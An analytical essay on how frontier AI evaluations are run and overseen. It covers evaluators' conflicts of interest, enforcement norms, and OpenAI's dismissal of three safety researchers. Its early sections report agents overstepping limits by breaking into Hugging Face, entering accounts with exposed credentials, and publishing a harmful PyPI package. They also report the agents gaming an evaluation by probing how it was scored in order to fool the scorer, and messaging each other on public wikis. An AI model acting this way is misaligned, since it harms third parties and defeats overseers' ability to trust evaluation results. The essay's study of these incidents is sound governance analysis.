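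OpenAI also relayed Irregular's statement that it had paused the evaluations, added safeguards and found no effect beyond the affected site's own data, though its audit was not finished. Irregular said the problems were no longer active and that it was preparing a white paper on how to run hacking tests safely. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they intended to keep working with Irregular.

Irregular had the most control over the test environment. It chose the name of a fictional company for one of Anthropic's tests, and the name turned out to match a real web address. OpenAI reported a similar coincidence. But the developers also chose to supply models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's instructions stated that Claude had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic could also have found the problem in April from its own records.

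A victim can't see the contract between a developer and its contractor, and shouldn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. It would be simplest for the developer to compensate the victim first and recover the cost from the contractor later if the contract allows it. A contractor might then take less care, although the prospect of repaying a large developer should be enough to keep it careful. Making contractors solely responsible would be worse. Developers can afford to compensate a victim, but paying could put a small evaluator out of business, and there are few experienced evaluators to replace it.

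An evaluator with several clients faces a further problem. Once Irregular knew about the fault, every developer that used the same environment needed a warning, but an evaluator's duty of confidentiality covers incidents such as a break-in by one client's model. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic and told it about related incidents at other labs, so confidentiality does not seem to have caused much delay in that case. An evaluator would still be wise to ask for a clause that lets it warn all its clients at once about a fault in its own systems.

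### How METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed terms with the company on 29 July. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. On 26 August they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also appeared on Redwood Research's website. OpenAI released its own technical report the same day. Fortune (2026) put the investigators' report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37.

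The agreement set seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators found that it had. The test's authors estimate that an agent cannot solve 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in the intended way, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. The finding was useful, but OpenAI's question was also the one most likely to shift some of the blame away from the company.

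The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat. Hugging Face would presumably have liked an independent opinion on all of these. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In September, other researchers reported the attack on RubyGems and found OpenAI's agents exchanging messages on public wikis.

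The investigators learned a good deal more on each of their three visits.

| Visit | Main evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in | A clear account of how OpenAI had chosen them |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with an explanation of the search | Many of the agents that had used the message board |
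| 15–16 August | A further, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board | Small parts of most transcripts, and messages sent elsewhere |

They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all, which they estimate covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. If OpenAI had not invited them back, their report would have been based on less than a quarter of that material. OpenAI had also selected the original transcripts for signs of intrusion, so from those alone they would have learned little about agents that used the board but did not join the attack.

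The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or test the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. METR wants investigators to have considerably more access. The Decoder reports that METR's list includes the ability to run every model involved and to search training data for similar incidents.

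OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 quotations from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from cuts noted in the text.

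OpenAI's influence went beyond redaction. It commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers can't see those changes. METR admits that the fear of deterring future invitations influenced the report, but this doesn't help them much either, because METR doesn't identify any passage it would otherwise have written differently. METR's need to consider what the next developer would tolerate also conflicts with the interests of the victim, Hugging Face, which would want as full an account as possible.

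Even so, the investigators disagreed with OpenAI about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. Its August report still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, though it acknowledged that models had also tried to trick the evaluator. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. This is arguably more worrying than stealing answers, because an agent that learns to deceive its scorer could make every later result unreliable, not just the result of one task.

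Hugging Face had published a detailed timeline from its own records on 28 July, so it did not have to rely on either report. The organisations in Anthropic's cases had not noticed the break-ins, so they probably depend much more on what others find. Anthropic said it was talking with METR about an independent review that would include access to all the transcripts.

### What counts as repair

The victims received mainly information and technical help. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the forensic investigation, contributed to its account of the attack, and gave it access to a programme that lets defenders use OpenAI's models for security work. OpenAI also helped JFrog reproduce the flaws in its software and check the fixes. Anthropic said it was working with the two organisations it had reached to put things right. It sent technical details to PyPI, a public software registry where Claude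 had published a harmful package that ran on 15 real systems.

This help was useful, but neither OpenAI's July statement nor Anthropic's account mentions money. After a break-in, a company has to pay staff or consultants to find out what the intruder saw and whether it left anything behind, even if it took nothing of value. Penetration-testing contracts often settle in advance who pays for accidental damage. An outsider has no such contract, so a developer that accepts responsibility should at least offer to cover these costs. Access to OpenAI's models is no substitute for that offer, especially as it costs OpenAI little and may bring it a regular user.

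Developers also have to decide who counts as a victim. OpenAI said that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services in the Hugging Face case, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. It promised to notify the services' owners but did not mention the account holders. The account holders have at least as good a claim to be told, since anyone else could still use their credentials.

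Hugging Face has since taken a precaution of its own. In September, Willison found a note to AI agents in its website's security file. The note said there was "no need to hack us" because a well-known hacking benchmark was publicly available on GitHub.

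## Who chooses and pays the evaluator, and does it matter?

OpenAI paid no fee for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it chose the investigators and will decide whether to invite them back. An evaluator in this position has a conflict of interest because it has a reason to please the company it judges. Even an honest evaluator may give that company the benefit of the doubt on a close call without noticing that it would have been harder on another company.

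### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

The evaluator's most obvious tie to the developer is the fee. The fee is usually the same whatever the evaluator finds, but the evaluator still has a financial reason to be lenient if the developer can hire someone else next time. Suppose the next contract is worth $500,000, and a lenient report raises the evaluator's chance of winning it from 50 to 90 per cent. The lenient report then adds 0.4 × $500,000, or $200,000, to the evaluator's expected revenue.

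An evaluator may also do other business with the developer, such as consulting for it or selling it products. Even if the evaluation is a small job, an unwelcome finding puts the larger relationship at risk. Free model access and computing credits can have a similar effect on an evaluator that takes no money, because it would have to raise funds to replace them.

The last kind of tie is the prospect of a job at the developer, or of selling the evaluation company to it. A job offer benefits one employee, so an organisation with a strict funding policy may still employ people who hope to work for the company they are assessing.

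### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Nobody seems to have tested by experiment whether such ties change what AI evaluators report. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while the measurements for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

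The researchers put a random half of the trial's 473 plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-check a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

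Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules. The approximate results for all pollutants were as follows.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when re-checked | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old rules, suspicious readings had clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the re-checks found only 19 per cent in that range.

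In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new rules, so better auditors did not cause the improvement. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that each depends on the others. Higher pay without re-checks would leave auditors free to take bribes. Re-checks without random assignment would still let a lenient auditor win more customers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

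### What carries over to AI

The auditors had an incentive to file false reports because a reputation for leniency helped them get hired again. An AI evaluator whose clients can go elsewhere has the same incentive to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

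AI evaluators can face a shortage similar to the below-cost fees in Gujarat, though they usually lack time rather than money. SecureBio, for example, had only four days with Astra, but unlike some of Gujarat's auditors, it disclosed the shortage publicly.

Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. Someone else can measure the smoke from a chimney ten days later and compare the readings. A second team can likewise repeat some AI tests, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer system. But if an evaluator concludes that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, a second team that disagrees may just have weighed the evidence differently. A bonus for matching the re-check could then reward evaluators for agreeing with one another.

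Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or disconnect its electricity, and in the year before the trial it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. The plants had to submit to an audit, whereas a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can usually refuse the evaluation. It can also accept the evaluation but show the evaluator very little.

The size of the effect may not carry over to AI either. Many of Gujarat's auditors were selling a document that nobody expected to be accurate. AI evaluators publish at least some of their work, and organisations such as METR exist because their staff worry about the risks. AI evaluators' reports are probably much less distorted than audits under the old Gujarat system, though nobody has measured this. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

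### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR refuses money from developers, which removes the most obvious tie to them. It says it also can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Besides donations, it has a small income from advising the European AI Office.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The objection is reasonable in principle, since investors and employees can both gain from a favourable report. It would be more persuasive with an example of such a tie changing a finding.

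METR's free access to models is a more definite problem. The $400,000 worth of access used in the Hugging Face investigation presumably cost OpenAI less, but without it METR would have had to raise the full sum from donors or do less work. The developer can also influence the text of an unpaid evaluation. Tom's Guide reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final version.

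The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI, has a similar policy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* says AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Credits are less worrying than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them, and accepting them from several competitors makes the evaluator less dependent on any one of them.

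### Accenture and Anthropic

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic. Accenture has two of the ties that METR avoids. Anthropic pays for the work, and in December 2025 the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other firms adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude.

Accenture therefore has its own reason to hope Claude is safe. If Faculty found a serious fault, Accenture's consultants would have to explain it to the customers they had advised to use Claude. Anthropic announced the agreement on 18 September, the same day the evaluators' open letter objected to such side business.

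*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in this area. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's share will go to Accenture as fees. Accenture's own investment also matters, because Accenture will presumably want to earn the money back, and its likely customers are the developers it would be evaluating.

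In Accenture's favour, its size would let it survive losing Anthropic as a client more easily than a small evaluator could. The agreement also isn't exclusive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* says Accenture will do similar work for other developers, while Anthropic will add other evaluators under different funding arrangements.

Anthropic said that it was paying the evaluator directly because the work was too urgent to wait, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out the contrast between this long-run view and the agreement it accompanied. Urgency is a fair reason to pay an evaluator now, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose a firm that also helps it win customers.

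### Goodfire and the offer from OpenAI

A possible sale can create a conflict of interest for an evaluator. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

If the report is right, the refusal is good evidence that Goodfire's leaders care about more than money. But OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire's owners now have some idea how much OpenAI's good opinion might be worth to them. An evaluator in this position could promise not to negotiate a sale with the developer during the assessment or for a year or two afterwards.

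The conflict of interest matters less because Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and a contractor and its client both want the job to succeed. The conflict would be more serious if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work as independent proof that its models were safe.

### The funding of FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept most of them unpublished so that developers could not train models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of the problems; earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent.

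Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and Epoch had not told many of the mathematicians who wrote them about this access. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, called the lack of openness a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

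Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. The public version of o3 solved only about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but Epoch used a different set of problems, and OpenAI may have given its own version more computing time. The main harm was that people who read about the 25 per cent score could not judge it properly, because they didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers.

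With disclosure, they would have known to be careful, but OpenAI could still have seen the answers. In the summer of 2026 AVERI and Google tried a technical way to keep a test secret from the developer. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side could read. According to MINT Research, AVERI could question the model without seeing its weights, and Google couldn't see the questions.

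The pilot had gaps because AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped to verify the enclave. The method also left the developer in control of publication. AVERI, which took no payment, gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Disclosure of interests is the easiest remedy, and AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, already includes it. Disclosure gives readers a reason to discount a finding, but they still can't tell by how much. And in Gujarat, where everyone knew who paid the auditors, the reports remained unreliable even though the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that they were.

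Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep their assessments strictly separate from consulting. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and make people wait before moving from an auditor to a developer or vice versa.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often start to worry when a client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each client's share of its fees below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven that want its services. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

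With pooled funding, developers would not pay their evaluators directly. They could pay a levy into a fund that a regulator or independent body administers, or business customers could contribute. Insurers could also pay for evaluations. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money on claims, so it should want an accurate report. However, some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has little reason to measure it. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular system, because evidence about the alternatives is scarce.

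Paying evaluators from a pool would not remove the incentive to write gentle reports if developers still chose the evaluators. In the earlier example, a gentle report was worth $200,000 because it made the evaluator more likely to get the next contract, and that would still be true if the money came from a pool. If a third party assigned evaluators by lottery, a gentle report would no longer improve the evaluator's chances, even if the developer paid. Brundage has suggested a rule of this kind, under which "auditees can pay but not select".

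The third party could be a regulator or an accreditation body, which would keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one for each assessment. It would also have to fix the fee and the minimum access in advance. Otherwise a developer could cooperate fully with a friendly evaluator but give a strict one only four days and a slow connection. Developers would need a right to object to an evaluator for good reasons, for example if its staff were working inside a rival. Without a limit on objections, a developer could keep objecting until it got the evaluator it wanted.

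### AVERI's assurance levels

How much independence an evaluation needs depends partly on the claims it is meant to support. The auditing framework that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 therefore sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with stricter rules for stronger claims. The costs below are the group's own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Independence | What it could still miss | Cost |
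|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of a model, plus some private information | Disclosure of conflicts | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some of the model's inner workings, internal documents, staff interviews | Waiting periods, several sources of income, published terms | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
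| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and authority to examine anything | Payment from someone other than the developer | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Perhaps several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps several million dollars a year |

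Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 at the earliest, and AAL-4 late that year. The levels quickly show readers how far to trust a report. An evaluator that reports no serious problem at AAL-1 has mostly taken the developer's word for what it couldn't test.

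The framework forbids payment by the developer only at AAL-3, which nobody can yet carry out. Anthropic's payments to Accenture would therefore be acceptable at the two levels that are feasible today. This seems too lenient. AAL-3 is difficult for technical reasons, such as the need to account for all the computing power a company uses, but changing who pays requires no new technology. METR and AVERI already work without fees from developers. Brundage and colleagues seem to share this concern, since they wanted progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026.

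### Are there enough unconnected evaluators?

The best argument against strict rules is that few organisations are both competent and unconnected to the developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. Many other experts own shares in the companies, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs quickly. METR's founder, Barnes, says METR has to compete with developers for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research.

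Excluding everyone with ties to developers could make evaluations worse. An evaluator with no ties but little knowledge may miss a fault that a former employee would have spotted quickly, and its report would then be falsely reassuring. Strict rules could also leave oversight to a few organisations. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

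Brundage and colleagues sensibly suggest that a recent employee of the developer may work on a narrow technical part of an evaluation but not lead it. The shortage is a good reason to accept such people, and to accept free access to models, which evaluators can hardly do without. It is a weaker reason to accept Accenture's consulting business, because that partnership doesn't make Faculty any better at finding faults. Accenture can probably supply more staff than METR, but Anthropic could have spent some of its $1 billion to help unconnected evaluators grow.

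Anthropic's plan to use evaluators with different kinds of funding could help show how much payment matters. METR, or another evaluator that Anthropic doesn't pay, could repeat a random fifth of Faculty's tests without telling Faculty in advance which ones. If Faculty's results were consistently more favourable, Anthropic and its customers would have a reason to suspect that the fee or the consulting business had influenced them. Knowing that someone might check its work could also make Faculty more careful, as it seems to have done with Gujarat's auditors.

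## How are the norms enforced without a neutral tribunal?

Gujarat's auditors answered to a regulator, but developers and evaluators have no such authority above them. If a developer cuts a test short or an evaluator reveals a secret, the other parties have to discover it and impose a penalty themselves. Scholars of private ordering have studied how people in other trades do this.

### Ranchers, diamond dealers, merchants and nuclear plants

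Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) describes how neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle. The law made ranchers pay for damage their cattle did in some parts of the county, but mostly did not in others. Residents everywhere followed the same rule that owners must look after their animals. A neighbour would first telephone politely. If the cattle kept coming back, he complained about the owner to others and might eventually threaten to harm the animals. Hardly anyone sued. Ellickson thought this worked because residents expected to live near one another for years, news travelled easily, and everybody had some power over everybody else. Gossip had little effect on one cattleman whose herd strayed repeatedly, and his neighbours turned to the county to change the law.

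Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) is about New York's Diamond Dealers Club, whose members sold one another valuable stones on a handshake. Members agreed to take disputes to the club's own arbitrators instead of a court. The arbitrators kept a case secret as long as the loser paid. If he didn't, the club posted his name for other dealers to see and told diamond exchanges abroad, which made it hard for him to trade anywhere. So the dealers did have a tribunal, which they had built themselves and staffed with people who knew the trade.

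Avner Greif's *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) uses letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue to study the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt had to trust an agent in Sicily to sell his goods and send back the money. Greif argues that merchants wrote to one another about their agents, and that they all refused to hire an agent who had cheated one of them until he paid compensation. By his account, in about 1055 traders as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with an agent in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzlement, and resumed only after he had settled. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) reply that the Maghribis also used courts and that the evidence for collective boycotts is thin. Greif has defended his reading, but if his critics are right, the best-known example of enforcement by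 reputation was also backed by ordinary law.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the closest parallel to AI. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which included staff borrowed from other utilities, gave each plant a confidential report and a grade. INPO showed the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant did badly had to face colleagues who knew its grade and knew that an accident there could ruin them all. This pressure failed for years at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The federal regulator shut the plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing report, and the company's top executives left.

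In each of these cases, people expected to deal with one another again, could learn who had broken a rule, and could impose a penalty that hurt. Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well, since a handful of developers and evaluators keep working together. Learning who broke a rule is a much greater problem, because NDAs keep most breaches between two parties, and METR let companies leave its spring 2026 pilot without anyone else knowing. INPO's method might suit AI better than full publicity, because it kept results from the public but shared them with the people whose opinion mattered. The Frontier Model Forum could in principle do the same, but its sharing agreement covers jailbreaks and threats, not whether members keep their promises to evaluators.

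### Which sanctions are available

| Sanction | Who can use it, and against whom | Case | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing access | A developer, against a rival, customer, red-teamer or evaluator | Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 | OpenAI lost the access but admitted no breach |
| Refusing to evaluate | An evaluator, against a developer | No public refusal is known; SecureBio narrowed its work on Astra after OpenAI offered five days | No; OpenAI then gave it four |
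| Publishing what the developer withheld | An evaluator, against a developer | METR revealed in May 2026 that Anthropic could veto its review | Anthropic gave up the veto in October, under other pressure as well |
| Public criticism | A developer's staff, against a rival | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without safety documentation | xAI published a model card in August |
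| Open letter | Staff, evaluators or academics, against developers | The evaluators' letter of September 2026 | Anthropic met most of the conditions, OpenAI fewer |
| Resignation | An employee, against the employer | Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development soon afterwards; the link is uncertain |
| Dismissal | A developer, against its own staff | OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 | Their former colleagues reportedly became afraid to talk to outsiders |

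Withdrawing access is the quickest of these and probably the most painful, and only developers can do it. Evaluators can refuse work, but the developer can then hire someone else, and the evaluator loses the information it exists to obtain. Evaluators would have more power if they refused together, as Greif's merchants did. They could agree, for example, not to assess any model in less than the time AEF-1 requires. Such an agreement might raise problems under competition law, and it would fail if one respected evaluator stayed out.

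An evaluator loses much less by publishing a list of what the developer withheld. In the Hugging Face case, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) named some of the events that its agreement with OpenAI left out, such as the continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. One reader, commenting on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, directed his criticism "entirely at OpenAI" for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The disclosure therefore led a reader to blame OpenAI, which the investigators could not easily have done themselves. It did not obviously change OpenAI's conduct, since in November the company again gave METR a narrower scope than METR wanted. The method also works only if the contract lets the evaluator describe its terms.

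A rival's staff know what a careful developer could have done, but their employer gains if customers believe their criticism. When Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised xAI, he wrote that he had hesitated because he worked for a competitor. Anyone could verify that xAI had published no safety documentation, which may be why his complaint worked, though xAI could have been planning to publish anyway.

Open letters can show how many insiders share a worry. In July 2026 more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies asked for a way to slow down, or "pace", the most advanced development. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers, in a post quoted by thezvi. But signatories often can't publish the facts that would prove their case. In the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, covered in VentureBeat's *More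 OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection for people who criticise AI companies over safety. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories offered few details. They answered that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking.

A few weeks earlier, exposure had changed OpenAI's conduct within days. Vox published exit papers under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and the company released most former employees from the promise. Here the evidence was OpenAI's own paperwork, so nobody disputed what it had done.

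Employees can resign only once, and they can't fully control which company their resignation affects. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on OpenAI's agents had shocked him, but he worked for Anthropic, so Anthropic lost a researcher over an attack by OpenAI's models. The employer can also deny the reason for a resignation. When a researcher left OpenAI alleging that it silenced research, OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

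A developer can also punish the people inside it on whom evaluators depend, and it doesn't have to explain itself.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry and was trying to persuade developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing".

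The most detailed account of the events is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid models that reason for longer without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

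METR had meanwhile brought in Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access.

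On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers and others to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

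| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they give secrets to outsiders? | They "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" | None of them ever shared confidential information outside the company | None published |
| Who leaked to The Information? | Its investigators suspected Greenblatt, according to Balesni | Not them | Greenblatt denies it |
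| Was the contact with METR improper? | Signal was not an approved channel, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals | Talking to METR was Korbak's job | METR declined to comment |
| What did Wang do wrong? | The access to an executive's email was not itself the problem | She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | None published |
| Did their safety views play a part? | No | Yes, according to Balesni and Korbak | None published |

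OpenAI's public explanation broadened over time. People familiar with the matter first told the Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October, the day after the researchers published a letter, the company's research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (full statement in Financial Express). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each of the three had broken its policies more than once.

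When a company keeps adding to its explanation, the explanation may be a pretext, or the first press reports may have described only part of a file that the company's lawyers wanted to keep private.

The three researchers say OpenAI gave its reasons for dismissing them only orally. Korbak says in his post, which Indian Express (2026) reproduced, that he heard "no details on what I said or did or when". Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She had asked for that access to be removed nearly a year earlier, but her phone still combined the two inboxes. Her case has no obvious connection to METR, so any single explanation for the three dismissals has to account for that.

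### What the Signal messages can prove

OpenAI could reasonably be suspicious of disappearing messages between its staff and someone it thought was leaking. Korbak answers that people across Silicon Valley treat them as a basic security practice. Both points can be correct, and the evidence is then weak. The odds that someone leaked, after such a discovery, are

odds before × P(disappearing messages if they leaked) ÷ P(disappearing messages if they did not)

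Suppose 90 per cent of leakers would use the setting, but so would 60 per cent of honest safety researchers. Using it would then raise the odds that a researcher was responsible by a factor of only 1.5. If OpenAI had put the chance at 10 per cent, it should now put it at 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any habit common among innocent people. The setting also destroyed any evidence that might have cleared the researchers.

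The Astra leak could have had many other sources. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could see the technical details of many projects. The company might have been nervous because, according to the same report, federal agents arrested a former OpenAI engineer in October and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

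OpenAI would not have needed to prove a leak if the researchers had broken a clear rule about where to discuss company business. Employers have good reasons for such rules, since they can't review deleted messages. Whether the rule was clear is also in dispute. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak believed he was following them.

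It is possible that they broke a rule and that OpenAI would have forgiven someone less troublesome. To find out, an outsider would need to know how many other employees used Signal for work and what happened to them. Balesni does not seem certain of the motive. He first wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Associated Press, 2026). He later said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

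### What a neutral party could have settled

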